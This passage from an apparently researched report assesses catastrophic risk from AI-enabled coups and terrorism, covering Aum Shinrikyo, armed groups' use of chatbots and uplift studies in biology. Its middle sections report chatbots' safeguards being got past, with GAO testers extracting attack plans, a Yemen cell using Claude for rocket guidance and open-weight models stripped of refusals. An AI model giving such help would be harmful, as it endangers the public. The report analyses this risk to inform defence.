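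A military commander already has weapons but usually controls only part of the armed forces. In an ordinary coup, officers must persuade thousands of soldiers to take part and other units to stay in their barracks. A general with enough autonomous weapons could do without most of the soldiers, but would still have to defeat or deter the other units and then govern the country. Commanders also rarely control how their AI systems are trained. Armies can make this kind of coup harder by buying AI from several suppliers and limiting how many autonomous weapons one officer commands.

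The head of state seems the most likely of the three to succeed, because the other two would have to defeat or deceive the state, while a president could use it. An alliance between a president and an AI company's chief executive could be even more dangerous, because it could combine legal authority with early access to the best models.

### Should the state take over?

Some people would go further than regulation and put frontier AI under government ownership, perhaps in a single national project. American law makes this difficult without an act of Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. China's leaders face no comparable obstacle, but they have not combined Chinese companies' computing power in one project.

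Security is one of the best arguments for a state project. A company's guards and engineers may be unable to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. A government could vet every employee and use its own spies to look for thieves, but it might still fail. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, the secret state project that built the first atomic bombs.

A single project would also end the race between companies in the same country. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk of disaster. A government would have more reason than a company to consider the harm a disaster would do to its citizens.

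But a national project could make the race between countries worse. Suppose the leading company is ahead of its foreign rival by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. In the same model, with known capabilities, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If nationalisation increased the lead to 0.3 but frightened the rival and raised enmity to 1 on both sides, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they show that merging companies could lower safety even while extending their country's lead.

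A state project would also make a coup easier, because no other developer in the country would have an equally good model to detect or resist a plot. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, and a government laboratory would have much less freedom to refuse. Private ownership does not eliminate the risk, because one company could pull ahead of the others and give its chief executive exclusive access to the strongest AI.

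The case for nationalisation is strongest if foreign theft or reckless competition between domestic developers is a greater danger than a coup. Governments can reduce theft and recklessness without owning the developers, by imposing strict security rules on all of them and helping them keep out spies. If a government takes over, dividing control of the project would be safer, for example by giving legislators and courts their own experts with full access to it.

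### When would a seizure of power be existential?

Most coups would not be existential catastrophes, even if the new government were cruel and lasted for decades. A dictatorship in one country leaves the rest of the world free to develop, and its own people may eventually recover. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent, repressive world government would be an existential catastrophe even if it did not kill millions of people, though a permanent world government that let people live well might not be.

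To be practically permanent, a dictatorship would have to keep reducing its annual chance of falling towards zero. If that chance is 2%, its chance of lasting a century is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI surveillance and automated police reduced the annual chance to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Dictatorships have fallen because their rulers died, their supporters quarrelled, their people rebelled or foreign armies invaded. AI could protect a ruler from rebellion and disloyal supporters, and keep enforcing the ruler's instructions after the ruler died. Foreign armies would remain a threat unless the regime's AI was strong enough to defeat them all. An AI-enabled coup is therefore much more likely to become an existential catastrophe in a country with a decisive lead in AI than in one that is behind.

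## Which armed groups would want a catastrophe

Most armed groups would be worse off after a catastrophe, because they want to rule, tax or win over the people it would kill. A few groups and individuals have wanted vast destruction, but none has yet had the means to cause it.

### Mass killing, collapse and extinction

A group seeking mass casualties wants to kill many people, usually to punish an enemy or frighten a government. A group seeking collapse wants to destroy the institutions and technology that a society depends on, and a group seeking extinction wants nobody to survive.

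Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, but it wanted to drive the United States out of the Middle East, not to end humanity. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial civilisation to collapse, which would have killed many people, but their deaths were not his goal. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) describes a further aim, to cause mass death by starting a war.

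Groups with similar motives can have different aims. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes the Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity a cancer that the planet must be rid of. Another environmental group, RISE, wanted to kill almost everyone and repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it had no use for a weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

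### Why most groups would hold back

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the rest of Ireland. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) points out that the IRA could not have achieved this by destroying global society. A gang that lives on ransoms needs victims who can pay. A movement that wants foreign governments to recognise it would lose any chance of that if it killed millions of people.

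A contagious disease is an especially poor weapon for such groups. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* explains that attackers cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and that vaccinating their own side would give the plan away.

These are good reasons for a political group to avoid collapse and extinction, but it may still seek mass casualties. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, according to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025). In June 2025 a senior member of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen said the organisation was still preparing attacks on the United States that would surpass those of 2001. An attack ten times as deadly as those of 2001 would still fall far short of millions of deaths, but a disease used as a weapon could kill that many if it spread further than its makers intended.

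Islamic State is harder to classify. Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* uses it as an example of a group that would defeat its own purpose by destroying the world, since it wanted to rule the Middle East. But Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016), published the same year, lists it among apocalyptic groups because its followers expected a final battle near the Syrian town of Dabiq. Its conduct fits the first description better. It taxed and governed millions of people, and talk of the apocalypse can attract recruits whether or not the leaders want the world to end.

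### Who might press the button

In *Agential Risks*, Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. To cause extinction on purpose, a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres found no notable group that had met both conditions. In 1997, for example, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves without attacking anyone else, while Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of outsiders but expected its own members to survive.

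Torres's two articles from 2016 describe four types of people who might press the button:

| Type | Possible reason | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | The present world must end before a better one can begin | Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| Radical environmentalists | Other species would be better off without humans | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children |
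| Negative utilitarians, who want above all to minimise suffering | Nobody can suffer if nobody exists | A man who objected to people being born without their consent and bombed a California fertility clinic in 2025 |
| Idiosyncratic attackers | A personal grievance grows into hatred of everyone | Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 |

Torres also includes superintelligent AI, which does not yet exist, and rogue states such as North Korea. North Korea's rulers are unlikely to want extinction because they want to stay in power, but Torres thinks a regime like theirs could cause an existential catastrophe by ruling the world permanently.

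Some of the examples are weak evidence of a wish to end the world. Torres thinks Harris and Klebold would have pressed the button. Harris wrote about killing mankind, but an angry teenager's diary does not show what he would have done. The clinic bomber fits his category only loosely, and killed only himself. Two years before that attack, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism.

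### From a wish to a programme

Very few people who say they want mass destruction try to bring it about. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. But killing everyone would be much harder for an individual than for a group, and nearly all of a group's members would have to share the same extreme belief. RISE, a group that two young men founded in Chicago in 1971, had this problem. Frightened recruits informed on the founders, and police arrested them within months.

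People with the relevant skills rarely want to use them to kill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios are distorting policy.

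The usual reply is that a catastrophe might need only one successful attacker, so even a tiny "apocalyptic residual" could be enough. Bostrom uses this term for people who would destroy civilisation whatever happened to them. Torres makes a similar argument about accidents. If 500 people could each destroy the world, and each had a 1% chance of doing so by mistake in a decade, the chance of at least one disaster in that decade would be 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

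The same formula applies to deliberate attacks. If N people each have an independent probability p of succeeding in a decade, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 500 people wanted to cause a catastrophe and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the risk that any of them would succeed is only about 0.5%. The number of willing attackers is therefore little use for estimating the risk without some idea of how likely each one is to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo is the best available test of how likely a willing group is to succeed, because it wanted a catastrophe and had a great deal of money and several years to try.

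### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He later called himself Shoko Asahara. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult's weapons, and researchers interviewed key members for it, including some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, summarises it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

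The cult attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. It had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, and it had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It recruited scientists and received hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, according to Peter Bergen's history of terrorists' weapons in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at the West Point military academy.

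In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should cause it themselves. Even then, the cult's members expected to survive, so they were not aiming for human extinction.

Its violence began with a cover-up. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned to avoid attention from the authorities. A few months later, members killed the dead man's best friend because he had tried to leave. They then murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, and their earlier crimes made it hard for them to back out. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they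 were for.

In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. This humiliation seems to have changed Asahara's goal from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. His followers bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium, acquired a Soviet military helicopter, and searched the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

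The biological programme began with botulinum toxin, a powerful poison. Danzig's team estimates that the cult made about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain it. The liquid did not harm the mice that members tested it on, and a man who nearly drowned in a tank of it showed no signs of illness. Members still released it near American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, without anyone noticing.

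That autumn police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult mistook this for the start of a wider raid and dismantled its laboratories. It resumed work in 1992, this time on anthrax. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. As far as anyone knows, the biological programme never harmed anyone, most likely because the cult never obtained a dangerous form of either bacterium.

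Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. Its members used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 they released it on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour and killed 13. Police were about to raid the cult, and its leaders probably hoped the attack would distract them. Police arrested Asahara that May, and Japan executed him and 12 of his followers in 2018.

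### How reassuring is Aum's failure?

Asahara concluded that the United States had exaggerated the power of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that American officials planned such a trick, but he agrees that such attacks are harder than people often suggest. Even if Aum had obtained dangerous bacteria, several other obstacles would probably have stopped it. He also warns that Aum was careless and that a later group might be more careful. Because Aum kept trying after every failure, he thinks the authorities should treat a failed attack as a warning of worse to come.

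Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich argue in the online magazine War on the Rocks (November 2026) that Aum's failure does not show that the danger is small, though they have often heard police and security specialists say that it does. In their view, the cult had educated members but lacked the right expertise and could not make good use of what it had. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and started a doctorate on viruses, but the programme used bacteria. He gave important tasks to people with no training in biology.

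The cult's structure made these problems worse. Secrecy kept members who had useful knowledge away from the work, and people who lacked it made technical decisions. Rather than wait two months to buy suitable equipment, Asahara told his followers to build their own, and it kept breaking down. Competition between members also encouraged them to use weapons that nobody had properly tested. Al-Qaeda had similar trouble with a microbiologist it recruited. He complained that he had too little time, money and help, and he was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself.

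Marshall and Juelich are right that a badly run programme can't show what a well-run one would achieve. But some of Aum's faults are hard for any illegal group to avoid. A similar group would also have to hide from the police, and could hardly ask outside experts to check its work. AI might change this by providing expertise without the group having to recruit another person who could inform on it.

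### The record since 2001

| Who | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Ivins, a US government scientist, according to the FBI | Letters containing anthrax, 2001 | Five deaths |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq | Chlorine bombs, 2006 to 2007 | The explosions killed people, but the gas apparently did not |
| Islamic State | Chlorine, and weak mustard gas from 2015 to 2017 | Dozens of attacks, with little success in killing people |
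| Islamist plotters in Britain, Germany and India | Ricin, a poison, in 2003, 2018 and 2025 | No attacks |

Bergen points out that Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and once controlled more people than live in New York City, yet could not build an effective programme for unconventional weapons. Terrorists have killed far more people with ordinary weapons. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. That was about ten times as many as Ivins killed, though Ivins was one of the leading American experts on biological weapons.

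According to Harmouch, American forces entering Afghanistan in 2001 found al-Qaeda laboratories for chemical and biological weapons, plans for nerve agents and videotapes of experiments. The invasion interrupted the work, so nobody knows how far al-Qaeda would have got. The low death toll since then may partly reflect successful prevention. Harmouch warns that al-Qaeda has regained safe havens while American intelligence has lost some of its reach.

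Twenty-five years is also too short a period to rule out a small annual risk. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 2% a year, there would be a 60% chance of getting through 25 years without one, but about an 87% chance of at least one over a century.

Exaggerating the danger can also do great harm. The Bush administration invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would give al-Qaeda weapons of mass destruction, which he did not have. Bergen reports that the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. They also gave rise to al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that used the chlorine bombs. Even so, Bergen expects AI and new biological techniques to put dangerous pathogens within terrorists' reach.

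### What armed groups would lose

Groups that hold territory have the most to lose from retaliation. After the September 11 attacks, the United States drove al-Qaeda from its Afghan camps and removed the Taliban government that had sheltered it. Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Syria in 2019, after years of bombing by an American-led coalition. Even rival governments would probably join forces against a group that killed millions of people.

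A pandemic would also reach the attackers' own fighters and families, who often live where hospitals are scarce. A worldwide economic collapse would ruin the donors, smugglers and taxpayers who fund them. But the collapse of a single country can help an armed group. Islamic State became much stronger during Syria's civil war, when the government lost control of large areas.

AI could make it harder for armed groups to hide. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects it to help extremists with propaganda, recruitment and planning, but also to strengthen the tools governments use against them. A government could use AI to compare phone records, payments and camera footage to find couriers and safe houses that human analysts would miss. A catastrophic attack would give governments a reason to watch everyone this closely, which would hurt armed groups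 that had nothing to do with the attack. Political groups therefore have some reason to keep dangerous weapons away from apocalyptic ones.

Retaliation is a weak deterrent against people who expect to die in their attack or who, like Aum's members, believe they will survive the end of the world. It also requires governments to know who was responsible. The FBI took almost seven years to name Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, and scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. An attacker who released a disease might reasonably hope nobody would ever recognise the outbreak as an attack.

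## What AI has added to armed groups' abilities

Armed groups already use AI to plan attacks, improve weapons and write software. There is no public evidence that AI has brought any of them close to killing millions of people. But groups that tried to cause a catastrophe, such as Aum Shinrikyo, failed largely because they lacked skill, and AI might supply some of that skill.

Uplift is the extra ability AI gives an actor, compared with the other means available to it. A chatbot that repeats a library book gives no uplift to someone who could have found and understood the book.

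### How to measure uplift

A controlled study of uplift compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. The result depends on what the second group has instead. AI looks very powerful compared with having no help, but much less so compared with a search engine and several weeks of free time. Most studies sensibly give both groups internet access, because almost any real attacker would have it.

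The choice of task also affects the result, because a chatbot can answer a written question for its user but cannot do the user's laboratory work. The participants' skill matters too. A beginner may learn a great deal from AI and still fail, while a trained scientist may need help with only one step.

A group with a good plan must still produce a weapon and use it successfully. If a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of then producing the weapon, and a 20% chance of using it successfully, its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. AI that guaranteed a sound plan would raise this to 2%, the most that better planning could achieve. If AI also doubled the chance of producing the weapon, the total would reach 4%. A study that scores only written plans is therefore weak evidence about attacks, unless attackers usually fail because of bad planning.

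### Boko Haram's AI teams

Boko Haram is an Islamist movement in north-eastern Nigeria that has split into two rival factions, one of them a branch of Islamic State. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members she interviewed in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 said they began using AI years ago. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both factions used AI to help with weapons, tactics and secrecy, and to review past missions.

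The fighters used ordinary products, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, according to ADF Magazine. Former commanders said their factions had set up AI teams of five to 20 people, who put questions to chatbots and passed on the answers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the commanders said AI had improved their drones, helped smaller units carry out better coordinated attacks, and reduced deaths among their bomb-makers and fighters.

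Juelich told the news agency AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. A year earlier, Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, tried to explain why terrorists were adopting AI relatively slowly. Part of the difference may arise because outsiders can see the propaganda a group publishes but not the questions it types into a chatbot.

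The interviews are good evidence that the factions used AI and organised people around it, but much weaker evidence that AI made them more effective, because nobody knows how the same units would have fought without chatbots. Foreign trainers also worked with the fighters, which might explain some of their improvement. Former commanders may exaggerate or misremember. The interviews ended in early 2026, so they cannot show what today's stronger models would add.

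It is also unclear in other cases whether the attackers needed AI. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports the organisation's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Bombers carried out attacks for more than a century before chatbots existed, so the cell might have succeeded without ChatGPT.

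### A rocket that appears to have failed

Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guided weapons. The cell was working on a rocket and two missile projects, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km. The Houthis control most of northern Yemen, but the cell's location does not prove that it worked for them.

Claude did the work of software engineers, writing and testing the programs that steer a rocket in flight. The cell's members ran several copies of Claude at once and used some to check the others' work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

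The cell eventually fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a usable weapon.

Anthropic judges uplift by how much AI increases the speed, scale and depth of an operation. By that standard Claude probably helped, since the cell needed to recruit fewer engineers. It is unclear how much it helped, because the cell's members already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, and there is no similar cell without Claude to compare them with. The failed test does not show how much Claude helped either, because rockets often fail during development, and a team that can quickly find the fault may be ready to try again sooner.

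The case also shows how little of a weapons programme a developer can observe. Anthropic can usually read customers' requests and Claude's answers and look for links between accounts, but it cannot inspect a workshop, read requests sent to another company's model or follow a file after a customer downloads it. Some services arrange for Anthropic to keep no record of their requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its view of the Yemen programme was limited. It closed the accounts it had linked to the cell, but by then the cell had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

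Governments and United Nations investigators usually reconstruct weapons programmes from captured hardware and public records, so they may learn a lot about the finished weapon and little about the planning. Combining this evidence with Anthropic's could reveal much more than either does alone. Neither would show how common this misuse is, because Anthropic picked its cases for being new and notable.

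### Asking chatbots for an attack plan

*Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, its staff tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced one in less than 12 hours, although each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account. Two plans were for bombings meant to kill many people, and two were for attacks on the electricity grid.

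GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The information was not new, but the chatbots combined scattered facts into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This could give the police less time to notice a plot.

The tests do not show which chatbot is most dangerous. GAO assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios at random and hid their names in the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The tests also do not show how much a chatbot would help a real attacker, because GAO did not compare its results with those of a second team that had only a search engine. GAO notes that the time needed varies with the user's experience, and professional investigators may be better at this than most would-be terrorists. The testers also did not have to obtain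 materials, build anything or avoid arrest.

Tech Against Terrorism tested many more models but put much less effort into each request. It asked 27 models almost 2,500 single questions based on real terrorist cases. The models refused outright 57% of the time. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what an attacker could easily find with a web search.

The models differed widely. Claude and Falcon3 ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax's model close behind. Two Mistral models and two open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed ranked lowest. The two with safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Open weights alone did not make a model rank badly, which suggests that developers who publish weights can still train a model to refuse, although others may later remove that training's effects.

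Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked only in English, did not follow up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it has identified. The GAO tests support this, since a persistent user got a plan from every chatbot. But an answer that a reviewer considers usable may not be enough for a frightened amateur to act on.

A larger test in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed it, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so a model that almost always refused could still fail. Suppose the test had 300 questions on such subjects and a model had an independent 0.3% chance of giving such an answer to each. It would fail with probability 1 − 0.997^300, or about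 59%. The strict standard makes sense for these subjects because one answer may be enough to help someone kill many people.

### The biology trials

Biological weapons matter more to catastrophic risk than bombings do, because a contagious disease can kill far more people than were present at the attack. Biology is also the area with the best controlled studies.

In January 2024, RAND published one of the earliest studies of whether AI models help people plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning an attack in a fictional scenario, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference between the plans made with and without AI. But twelve teams were too few to detect a small or moderate effect, and the models they used are now far out of date.

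By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into results.

AI can help beginners solve biology problems relevant to weapons, at least on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

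The advantage almost disappeared in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks over eight weeks. The tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants had only the internet. The rest also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

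AI may still have helped participants in the trial. Active Site, which ran it, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 narrower measures. When the tasks were pooled, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With 76 or 77 people in each group, it would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%. It could fairly reliably have detected a tripling or more. The result is therefore strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not let beginners make viruses at will, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect, which could still matter if many people tried.

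AI models have also changed since the trial. If the length of the tasks they can complete has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it is now about 20 times what it was then, though that estimate comes mostly from software tasks and may not apply to laboratory work. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer be sure of this for its current models.

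Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had scientific training, but in the wrong field. Someone like him could need much less help than the trial's participants, and might know enough to notice when a chatbot was wrong. Public trials have not yet shown how much a frontier model would help someone with this kind of background in a real laboratory.

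### Gradual change or a coming disaster?

In a July 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Subrahmanian does not expect AI's help with propaganda, recruitment and planning to transform terrorism overnight. Past experience supports his view. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and reliable weapons, and most of the sophisticated attacks that experts feared never happened.

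Stephen Casper and colleagues take the danger of a sudden, major attack more seriously in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that uses AI. It describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may happen.

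Testable predictions are useful in a field full of vague warnings. But a prediction about how an attack will happen is not evidence that it will happen soon, and the nine predictions may be impossible to check for years. Juelich is one of Casper's co-authors, so the pre-mortem and the Boko Haram interviews are not fully independent reasons for alarm.

Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, think AI is especially useful to al-Qaeda and Islamic State because both depend on scattered branches and sympathisers, who can now prepare an attack with less effort. They argue against both panic and complacency.

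The evidence so far fits Subrahmanian's view of AI's effects better than it fits the most alarming forecasts, but it fits less well with the belief that armed groups are slow to adopt AI. A group can adopt a new tool quickly and still get only modest results for years, until the tool becomes good enough to help with the step that had been stopping the group. Its past results would give little warning that this was about to happen.

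### From bombs to millions of deaths

An attack that killed 100 people would have to succeed 10,000 times to kill a million. Better planning of ordinary attacks can cause terrible suffering, but such attacks cannot plausibly add up to a catastrophe. The GAO tests and most of the requests in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark are therefore poor evidence about catastrophic risk.

Determined users can get dangerous help from leading chatbots despite the safeguards, and a user who wanted a biological weapon might be just as persistent. The Boko Haram interviews show that an armed group can train its members to use AI and build it into daily work, even in a poor region during a war. An apocalyptic cult with money and educated members could presumably do this at least as well, but it is less certain that AI would help. AI could have told Aum's leaders that their equipment was unsuitable, but Asahara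 might not have listened.

The armed groups known to use AI most are not the ones most likely to want a catastrophe. Boko Haram's factions tax and govern people in the areas they control, so they have a lot to lose. The biological cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists rather than armed groups, and Anthropic does not accuse those scientists of intending harm.

An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. This is reasonable if a company wants to prevent the AI-assisted killings most likely to happen next year, but one concerned with millions of deaths should still give priority to biological attacks, because even a small chance of a pandemic could mean more expected deaths than many bombings. The two aims overlap, since staff looking for one kind of attacker may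 find the other.

### Safeguards and customer checks

Safeguards on hosted models can limit how much help a user gets, even when they don't stop the user completely. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to rely on the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited, mostly clerical help.

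Stricter filters would also block useful science, because research on how a virus spreads can contribute to either a vaccine or a weapon. Developers could partly avoid this by checking who their customers are. They could then give a known laboratory help that they refuse to an anonymous user, and investigators would know whom to question if something went wrong.

These checks work only if the customer is the real user. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it is unavailable, but the operator was back within days. A small armed group might find it harder to run such a platform, but it could buy access from one. It could also recruit a scientist with a genuine job and a clean record, as Aum recruited university graduates.

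None of this applies to downloaded open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test these models for terrorist misuse before release and governments to track the spread of versions without safeguards, but it does not want open-weight models banned. Tracking could lead large websites to stop hosting the versions without safeguards, but people could still share copies privately.

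The most useful time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to offer if someone removes its safeguards. It can also test the model with its refusals removed, since attackers would use that version. If that version gave serious help with a contagious weapon, keeping the weights private would be the only reliable safeguard.

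Physical controls still work after publication. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse dangerous sequences, and shops can report suspicious purchases of chemicals. These measures work whichever model an attacker used, and they hinder production, the stage where Aum failed and most participants in the laboratory trial got stuck. But an attacker can get around them by finding one careless supplier, and they do nothing to stop someone who already works in a well-stocked laboratory, as Bruce Ivins did.

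## How one actor's conduct raises the danger from another

If ten actors each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. With a hundred actors, it is 63%. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is each actor's chance and n is the number of actors. When the total risk is small, it is roughly n times p, so halving the number of actors reduces it about as much as halving each actor's chance.

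One reckless actor can add as much risk as many careful ones. If ten actors each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. Adding an eleventh actor with a 10% chance raises the total to 18.6%, slightly more than adding ten more actors with a 1% chance each.

Companies, states and armed groups change one another's chances of causing a disaster, often without meaning to. The sums above leave out these effects.

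### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, it will happen too often. The person who most overestimates the step's value decides for all. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

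In the model, each agent estimates the step's true value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

The five agents could be companies with equally capable AI models, each deciding whether to publish the weights. If four keep their weights private and the fifth publishes, armed groups can get the capabilities the other four were withholding, and nobody can undo the release. The bias towards publishing is probably stronger in practice than in the theoretical model, because a company may also expect to profit from publishing.

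Agents who know about the curse can demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under one set of assumptions, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. The agents could also vote. In the example with five companies, a majority would wrongly approve publication only about 3% of the time. If publishing were worth +1, a majority would still approve it about 97% of the time.

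Votes are much harder to arrange between countries than within one. If every company follows only its own country's laws, the most permissive country effectively sets the limits for the world. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An American ban would not have stopped Moonshot or Zhipu from publishing their models in China.

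The unilateralist's curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, because any one actor can block it. If ten developers all had to join a pause in frontier training, the pause could fail because one of them wrongly thought that pausing would do harm.

An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who act alone have usually done the world a service. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a strong example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. The objection is weakest when nobody can undo the action and the worst possible harm far exceeds the best possible benefit, as with publishing an AI model that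 could help someone make a contagious biological weapon.

### When actors influence one another

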